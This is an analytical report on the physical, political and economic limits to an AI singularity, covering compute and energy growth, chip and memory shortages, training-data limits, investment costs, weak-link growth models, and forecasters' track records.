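So far the waits have not stopped growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year. The ratio between these growth rates, 1.4, matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Most of the growth in computing power has therefore come from using more electricity.

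The IEA expects growth in data centres' electricity use to slow. In its central forecast, their use rises from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, while use by AI-focused data centres triples. That tripling means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% recorded in 2025. If hardware efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the extra electricity would support about 16 times as much AI computing in 2030 as in 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, it would increase nearly 100-fold in five years. At the slower rate, the same increase would take a little over eight years, a delay of about three.

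Ostrovsky is more optimistic, because energy costs little compared with the chips that use it, so operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. On current trends, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 for all of US industry in 2025. Ostrovsky also notes that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, though operators have yet to solve the technical problems. Turbines and transmission lines take time to build even when there is money for them, so the IEA's caution about the next few years seems justified. But the IEA expects these bottlenecks to ease after 2030, leaving room for faster growth. Its evidence supports a limit on how fast AI can grow for the rest of this decade, but gives no reason to expect a limit on what AI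 can do.

### Chips, packaging and memory

Manufacturers make an accelerator by packaging a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to the IEA, packaging held back production in 2025, and memory has limited the output of AI servers since the second half of that year. Leading systems used less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will use more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

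Even so, the shortage leaves room for substantial growth. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current memory production can support up to 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. A data centre needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so these servers would require about 32 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Measured by power, the capacity added in one year could therefore slightly exceed that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

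Sales in 2026 also show both constraint and growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter to the third, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

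A sudden loss of supply could matter more than the gradual shortage. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination, and they have no substitute for it in high-performance chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the Middle East conflict damaged its plants in 2026. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Manufacturers kept producing by using stocks and other suppliers, as Broadcom's later growth shows. A longer disruption could delay every date in a forecast.

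Chip shortages also affect countries unequally. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A planner should not assume that a limit on one country's AI developers applies equally to another's.

### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Some of its assumptions can now be checked against Epoch AI's later data, including the finding in *Trends in AI supercomputers* that performance per chip rose about 1.6-fold a year.

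| Expectation in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | New Carlisle reached about 1.1 gigawatts in early 2026 |
| The number of AI chips produced grows by 30% to 100% a year | Computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, which implies about 56% more chips if performance per chip grew 1.6-fold |
| Power becomes the main constraint before chip production | Memory was already limiting server production by early 2026, while grid connections were also scarce |
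| The largest training runs grow fourfold a year | xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025; at fourfold growth, a run 400 times larger would follow in late 2029 |

The forecast has been accurate about the pace of construction but less accurate about which constraint would come first. The last row is the least certain, because companies often keep the size of their training runs secret.

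A one-gigawatt site can already support a much larger training run than Grok 4's. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If such a site ran 670,000 H100s at 40% of that speed for 100 days, it would complete about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, nearly five times as many as Grok 4's run. The run Epoch AI projected for 2030 would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents and about 6 gigawatts.

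Planned sites suggest that growth may slow before then. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the largest single site to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, with no larger one until October 2027. It expected a site of 3.7 million by January 2028, whereas the seven-month doubling time implies about 5 million. But companies may be planning sites that Epoch AI does not track, and they can link several sites for one training run. The dates also slip; in November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass one gigawatt in January, but it seems to have done so in March.

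### Local opposition

Communities can block a data centre even when the company has the chips and power for it. By CNBC's count, voters in ten US states decided 41 measures restricting data-centre construction in November 2026, and they voted against the data centres in nearly all of them. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early results from a June vote in Monterey Park suggested a permanent ban would pass easily.

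State governments have been more cautious. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data-centre construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state politics. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to cut tax subsidies for data centres, and eight states passed them, according to CBPP, a policy research institute. Opposition has disrupted the plans of the largest technology companies and brought President Trump to the industry's defence, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

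Opponents were already holding up large investments before the 2026 votes. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that they blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Companies can move to places with less opposition, but they have tended to build near cities. Of the 21 large AI sites that Kauf counts as being built in the country, all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more residents.

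A local ban mainly forces a company to find another site, which delays construction. A national moratorium could slow the growth of computing power for as long as it lasted. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* counts tight regulation among the most credible reasons current trends might break. Politics rather than physics determines whether this limit loosens or tightens, so a planner has to forecast it as a political question.

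### Training data

AI companies train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens and the indexed web about 500 trillion. Efficient training requires the model and its data to grow together, so about 30 times more data supports a training run about 900 times larger. A run of about 8 × 10^28 operations would therefore exhaust web text, and that is somewhat smaller than the run projected for 2030. Adding images, video and audio moves the limit to between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 operations, a range too wide to help much in setting a date.

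The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes the stronger claim that the real shortage is of knowledge. Books and the internet already condense most of what people have learned, so an AI trained on all of it would at best resemble a very intelligent person who remembered everything. The essay argues that going further would require new knowledge, which AI can get only by slowly testing ideas in the real world. This would limit how capable AI could become.

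The essay makes an exception for games such as Go and chess, where a program can learn from millions of simulated matches because the simulation is exact. This exception has turned out to cover much more than games. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can train AI on computer-checked solutions that no person has written. OpenAI's October papers on open problems included results that were not in any training data. Human knowledge therefore doesn't limit what AI can achieve in fields where computers can check the work. Elsewhere, AI still has to collect evidence from the world, which limits its speed.

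### The time training and experiments take

A training run updates the model after each batch of data, and each update must finish before the next can start. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size they add little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these delays would cap a training run on existing designs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations. Even the lower figure is 15 times the size of the run projected for 2030.

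The speed of light adds to the delay when a company trains one model at distant sites. Epoch AI considered an extreme case, an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop and each update needs two trips, so there is time for about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the data centres could complete a run of about 6 × 10^31 operations, 300 times the projection for 2030. Distance therefore does not prevent a company from building several smaller sites where one large site cannot get enough power.

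Companies could also train models for longer, but Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year. Algorithms improve so quickly that a company gains more by starting later with a better method.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites drug discovery, which has become steadily harder despite better tools, and robots that learn a skill in simulation but then fail at it in reality. Many copies of an AI system could run experiments in parallel, but each would still take time. This is a serious objection to forecasts that medicine, manufacturing or weapons will advance as fast as software. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which most of the experiments are computations. However, the two-year wait for a chip factory could still slow an explosion that depended on better hardware.

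### The limits set by physics

Landauer's bound is the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses the bound to argue against runaway improvement, on the assumption that reversible computers, which could avoid erasing information, are impractical.

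Today's hardware is far from Landauer's bound. An H100 uses about 1,700 watts, including overheads, and performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 1.7 × 10^−12 joules per operation. That is about 600 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, hardware could become about 60,000 times more efficient before reaching the bound. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, that would take more than thirty years. Real circuits will stop improving sooner, because they need extra energy to avoid errors and move data. The bound does limit efficiency, but a planner working to 2035 can ignore it.

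The post's other assumptions concern diminishing returns. Dividing a calculation among more chips never speeds it up in full proportion, and running a chip faster raises its power use disproportionately, so getting the same result in half the time takes more than twice the energy. The post also assumes that intelligence grows more slowly than compute. These are good reasons to expect each step to take more resources than the last, but they don't show that progress stops, since companies can also make each calculation more useful.

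The limit on shrinking transistors is a nearer concern. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites forecasts that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end by about 2025. Yet the performance of each chip in leading AI supercomputers rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Designers found gains besides smaller transistors, including less precise arithmetic. An H100 chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Designers can halve the number of bits only a few times, because a number needs at least one.

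### Whether hardware gains are nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes the best-known version of this argument. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that people who forecast superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process. A chip has to fetch data from memory before it can calculate anything, and moving the data takes time and energy, so faster arithmetic is of little use if the chip spends its time waiting for data. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) describes the time and energy needed to move data as the core of Dettmers's case.

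Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, replied that developers leave much of the performance of existing chips unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his claim that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this being true, but measurements from 2026 give Fu some support. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

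Software has also improved much faster than hardware. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Hardware efficiency has improved only 1.4-fold a year, so the remaining sevenfold gain must come from better algorithms, smaller models and better use of the chips. AI can therefore come to use much less energy per task even while hardware stands still. This is weaker evidence that the best models would keep improving, because the figure measures the energy needed for the same task, and some of the most valuable algorithms have helped only in larger training runs.

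If Dettmers is right that hardware has almost stopped improving, growth in AI computing power would depend on how much electricity companies can get. With power supply growing at its recent rate, the largest site would double its computing power every ten months instead of every seven. On the IEA's forecast, AI computing power would only triple by 2030 instead of rising 16-fold. Stalled hardware and scarce electricity together would therefore slow progress much more than either would alone. But Dettmers's title claims that human-level AI will not happen at all. To show that, he would also have to show that such an AI needs more computation than companies can get from the chips they can still build.

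The human brain is the main evidence against such a ceiling. It runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt site uses as much power as 50 million brains. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, and the site uses that much in under 13 seconds. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible on a tiny fraction of the energy that AI companies already have. The sceptic who wrote *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, and who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, conceded to a reader that there must be "huge efficiency gains" somewhere.

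He also gave reasons why engineers may not find those gains soon. Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, so the energy used in one lifetime understates the total. Neurons may also compute in ways that are hard to reproduce in silicon, and the brain's circuits are organised differently from artificial networks. The brain proves that human-level intelligence can be energy-efficient, but it does not show whether today's chips can match that efficiency or when other hardware might.

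The human brain does not set an upper limit for computers. One reader pointed out that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a computer.

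## Estimate the limits of money and economic adoption

Even where power, chips and data are available, companies can raise their spending on compute only as fast as investors and lenders will fund it. Their willingness to do so depends on how quickly the rest of the economy finds profitable uses for AI.

### What staying on trend would cost

The growth in spending is the growth in compute multiplied by the change in its price. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the historical fall in the price of compute at around 30% a year. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 projection, their cost grows 2.8-fold a year (4 × 0.7).

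The starting cost is fairly small. Repeating xAI's 2025 Grok 4 training run would take about 350 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their full speed, which would cost $0.7 billion at Todd's rental price of around $2 an hour. On the same trend, the run 400 times larger that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would cost about $60 billion.

Total investment is much closer to a limit. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the US spends roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres, computers and communications equipment. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the price per unit of computing power has been falling by 30% a year. To sustain that growth, spending has to grow 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75-fold a year. The table shows what happens if both trends continue and GDP stays the same.

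| Yearly multiplications | Largest training run (2.8-fold a year from 2025), share of US GDP | All data-centre investment (1.75-fold a year from 2026), share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 23% |
| 6 | 1% | 72% |
| 8 | 8% | more than all of GDP |

After four multiplications, data-centre investment would exceed all other private investment in the United States, which Furman puts at 16.1% of GDP. That is hard to imagine outside a war economy. If prices stopped falling, three multiplications would take data-centre investment to 39% of GDP. Prices rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, which Todd describes as the first sharp increase.

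These starting points are rough. Furman's $840 billion includes a lot of ordinary computing equipment, and only about half of it is above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Starting from that half would delay each figure in the last column by a little over a year. Sharing the cost equally across the whole world economy, which is roughly four times the size of the American one, would add about two and a half years. The training run's figure leaves out experiments. If these use nine times as much compute as the final run, as in an estimate for OpenAI cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the research bill would reach any given share of GDP about two years sooner than the cost of the run alone.

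Professional forecasts put investment well below the trend. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be larger, relative to the economy, than the booms in railways, highways and telecommunications. But it averages only $1.3 trillion a year, which spending would exceed after a single year of 1.75-fold growth.

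Limits on spending would slow the growth of compute, probably before 2030, but would not stop it. If spending stayed flat while prices fell by 30% a year, the computing power that companies bought each year would still double every 23 months, compared with every nine months now. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute to slow, even though their fast-takeoff scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI reaching superintelligence during 2027.

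### Whether revenue can pay for it

AI companies' sales have grown faster than their costs need to grow. Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Anthropic alone was earning around $65 billion a year by September. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but thinks that may be too high.

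Revenue is still far smaller than investment. If revenue grew 3.2-fold a year, the slowest of those three rates, and investment grew 1.75-fold, revenue would match investment in about three and a half years. Each would then be about $6 trillion a year, or 18% of today's US GDP. For AI companies to sell that much, AI would have to do a large part of the economy's work. If investment instead levelled off at $1.3 trillion, revenue would match it in a little over two years. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the investment serves Google, Meta and other companies whose AI revenue is not in the total, and because revenue is not profit.

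Until sales catch up, companies have to draw on other earnings or on investors. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in July despite strong revenue growth. The seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value that day. The economist Jared Bernstein, speaking with Paul Krugman in November, called the boom "probably a bubble", although he also expects AI to raise productivity significantly (*bubbel trubbel*, Krugman, 2026). Both can be true, as in the railway booms, when investors lost fortunes on lines that stayed in use.

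Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the AI build-out had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the country imports about three-quarters of the additional equipment. Including the stock-market boom brings the effect to 0.6%. If both booms ended, growth in the same model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. He stresses that these estimates come from a single model. They measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any productivity gains from using it. A crash could therefore do little damage to GDP while severely cutting purchases of the chips that a singularity forecast depends on.

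### Weak links

If a process takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80% of it a hundredfold, that part takes 0.8 hours and the rest still takes 20. The total is 20.8 hours, so the process runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI made the first part instantaneous, the process would run only 5 times faster. Also doubling the speed of the slow part would help far more, cutting the total from 20.8 hours to 10.8 and making the process about 9.3 times faster than at the start.

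In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so that plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever is still expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In the standard example, machines transformed farming, and its share of GDP fell towards zero.

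In their model, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady exponential rate. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks they perform are essential and costly. Such tasks can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

Computing is the best historical evidence that large technical gains need not speed up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

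Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and AI makes it infinitely productive while nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP.

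| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

They prefer a value of 0.3. They also simulate a future in which AI automates both production and research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, incomes become infinite around 2060, provided that AI can eventually do every task.

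The weakest input to Jones and Tonetti's forecasts is the pace of automation. They asked ChatGPT's research tool how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume that the history of some existing industry is a fair guide to AI, which Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes. Jones and Tonetti's fastest case has growth of 13% by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. The weak-link argument is sound as long as some essential tasks stay slow, but it provides no way to predict how long they will.

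### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in US economic data up to about 2015. He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, growth can accelerate without limit only if information technology easily replaces other inputs to production (an elasticity of substitution above 1). With an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth stays unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

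The model implies that several things should be visible in advance, and he checked six of them.

| What an approaching singularity should bring | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative |
| A rising share of income goes to owners of capital | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| The stock of capital grows ever faster than output | Negative |
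| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Faulty statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth outside information technology | Negative |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. They were shifting it slightly away from those goods, as Baumol's cost disease implies.

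Newer data have not changed the productivity result. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve measure of how much output businesses get from given amounts of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively they use them. It grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026. Output per hour rose by about 2.5%, which could be mistaken for a technology boom without that adjustment.

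The capital share has kept rising, from 33% for private business in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the share exceeds 80%, a level it would reach around 2120 if it kept rising at the recent rate. The test of information technology's share of capital is the most likely to give a different result today, because data centres have absorbed so much investment. Private investment in everything else has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24, according to Furman.

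Nordhaus's estimates that a singularity is a century away are the weakest part of his analysis. He extended past trends at a steady rate, but in his own model the change comes slowly and then very fast, so if the model is right, his dates are too late. The elasticity he used also comes from an economy in which computers could not do most jobs. His tests show that no singularity had reached the economy by 2015, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could replace workers in general.

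### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first figure would make the economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise be and the second about 7%, both far short of a singularity.

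The evidence since then is closer to Acemoglu's figure. According to Feng, Furman told Yicai in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to US labour productivity since 2019. If nearly all of that came after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, it amounts to about 0.14 points a year, though labour productivity is not quite the measure Acemoglu used. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds small effects so far and attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

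Today's figures may be low partly because companies are still learning to use AI. Furman sorts companies into three groups. Some lose productivity at first because they hire people to work out how to use AI, some have barely started, and perhaps 10% already gain a lot. As the first two groups catch up, he expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, but not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. That would be a larger boost than either published estimate, even though he believes it could come from existing models. Acemoglu's figure, which was not meant to cover AI that can do nearly every job, therefore seems reasonable for the first few years but doubtful for the decade.

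### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, and gives three arguments that it could happen.

The strongest argument for faster growth is that AI would let people buy more labour as output rises. Today higher output pays for more machines but not for more workers, so growth stays steady. If AI could do the workers' jobs, higher output would pay for more of everything, including research. In a calculation based on an estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth then accelerates as long as doubling all the physical inputs raises output by at least about 60%. Economists usually assume that it would raise output by 100%.

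The second argument needs no new technology beyond the AI itself. It relies on an estimate that enough computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could expand its digital workforce fast enough for explosive growth. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher than assumed, this would be unlikely at 2023 prices. By Todd's later estimate, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour can run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability, so a year of continuous work by one of them costs about $1,750. The obstacle therefore seems to be that such workers cannot yet do most jobs, not that they cost too much.

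In their third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that weak links exist. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks with practically unlimited productivity and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold, which would mean explosive growth if it happened within about 17 years. The formula that Jones and Tonetti use gives only a tenfold rise for the same case, because their thought experiment leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu instead move all the displaced workers and machines to those tasks, which multiplies the work done on each by ten. Even with Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of 0.3, this move would raise output 27-fold. How easily a redundant accountant can become an electrician or a nurse may therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

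Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections to explosive growth. They think five are unlikely to prevent it: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people cannot trust to act as intended, and growth that official statistics miss. They think the other four, including physical limits and people's preference for human service, are very unlikely to prevent it. They conclude that if AI can do almost all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

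The ratings are judgements, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that several objections could be right together for the same underlying reason. They also took the near-complete automation of work as given, so their review does not address when AI will reach that point. They doubted the objection that governments could hold back such a valuable technology for decades. It now looks more serious, because the votes against data centres in November 2026 show that opposition can grow well before the large economic gains arrive.

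### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity and the computer did. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, quotes their essay at length in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They also argue that some knowledge comes only from experience in the world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because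 engineers could not safely let unreliable cars learn by crashing on the road. They expect societies to refuse, for similar reasons, to let AI experiment freely with medicine or economic policy. They say this argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit.

The AI Futures Project replies that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users, not on cautious hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that AI may learn from much less experience, since a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. Its main reply is that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to overcome obstacles that look permanent today. On this view,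 the most important early users are the AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use their own models.

Data on AI use give some support to each side. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Adoption is fast by historical standards and ahead of expectations, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The share of professionals who have tried a tool is a poor measure of how much of their work it does.

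The AI Futures Project has the better argument about AI companies' use of their own models, since METR's report on Anthropic describes this kind of rapid use. Its claim that superintelligence would then remove the obstacles elsewhere is much less well supported. The claim assumes that the self-improvement loop keeps accelerating, which estimates of returns to research neither confirm nor rule out, and that a more intelligent system can shorten a clinical trial or persuade a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about hospitals, courts and factories, where law and liability cause delays as much as the limits of the technology do.

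### Capability and GDP can diverge

A forecast of a singularity in AI capability can be right even if a forecast of one in GDP is wrong. A singularity in capability needs a few companies with enough chips and a strong enough feedback loop. A singularity in GDP also needs millions of businesses to reorganise, and robots or people to do the physical work. Slow adoption is direct evidence against explosive GDP growth, at least while the slowness lasts.

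Slow economic adoption counts against a capability singularity only indirectly, mainly by reducing investment. If customers buy less AI than investors expect, spending on chips will stop rising and compute will grow more slowly. That would delay a singularity that depends on more chips. It would have less effect on a software intelligence explosion, though companies would start one with fewer chips. A sceptic who cites weak productivity figures has to show that the shortfall is large enough to cut investment, and by late 2026 revenue was still growing faster than almost anyone had predicted.

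GDP would also give late warning. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the historical pace of automation, a future in which growth explodes and one in which it dies away look the same for 75 years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even if people's preferences hold GDP down, chip production, energy use or military strength could still grow explosively. Weak links hold back rapid economic gains much more than they prevent harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can break a chain, so an AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it raises growth much.

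## Weigh the forecasters and their records

Heinz von Foerster's 1960 curve for world population, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, roughly matched the actual population for more than thirty years. Li and colleagues describe it as a hyperbola in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The table starts the curve at the 1960 population of three billion.

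| Year | Years left | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 1993 | 33 | 6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 17 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2018 | 8 | 24 billion | 7.7 billion |

Someone who checked the forecast in 1993 would have found the total within 10% of the curve, but the growth rate would have given a much earlier warning. On the curve, yearly growth equals one divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1993. Instead, it peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1.5% by 1993.

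The usual explanation for the good fit is that a larger population produced more food, tools and ideas, which supported a still larger population. That loop accelerated only while people used their gains to raise more children. As countries grew richer and schooling and contraception spread, families became smaller. This change had hardly begun in the two thousand years of population data, so the curve could not account for it. A curve fitted to AI progress has the same weakness, since returns to research could later fall below 1.

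Such a forecast also does not become proportionally more precise as the date approaches. When each improvement doubles the software's quality, Li and colleagues start with an average wait of 19 months and a range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once progress is ten times faster, the average wait is 1.9 months and the range is about 1 to 3.2 months, which is just as wide relative to the wait. This is true even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly.

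Credentials are a poor guide to which forecaster to trust. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. Tetlock later scored experts on their predictions. A planner can do the same with AI forecasters by collecting dated predictions with probabilities, keeping the old versions when forecasters revise them, and noting who gains if people believe them.

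Vague predictions are hard to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, they rated a similar claim, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, as fairly accurate.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its forecasts. The record begins with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the group's best estimate. In November 2025, the group explained in an added note that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that the medians, the dates by which it put the odds at even, were somewhat later.

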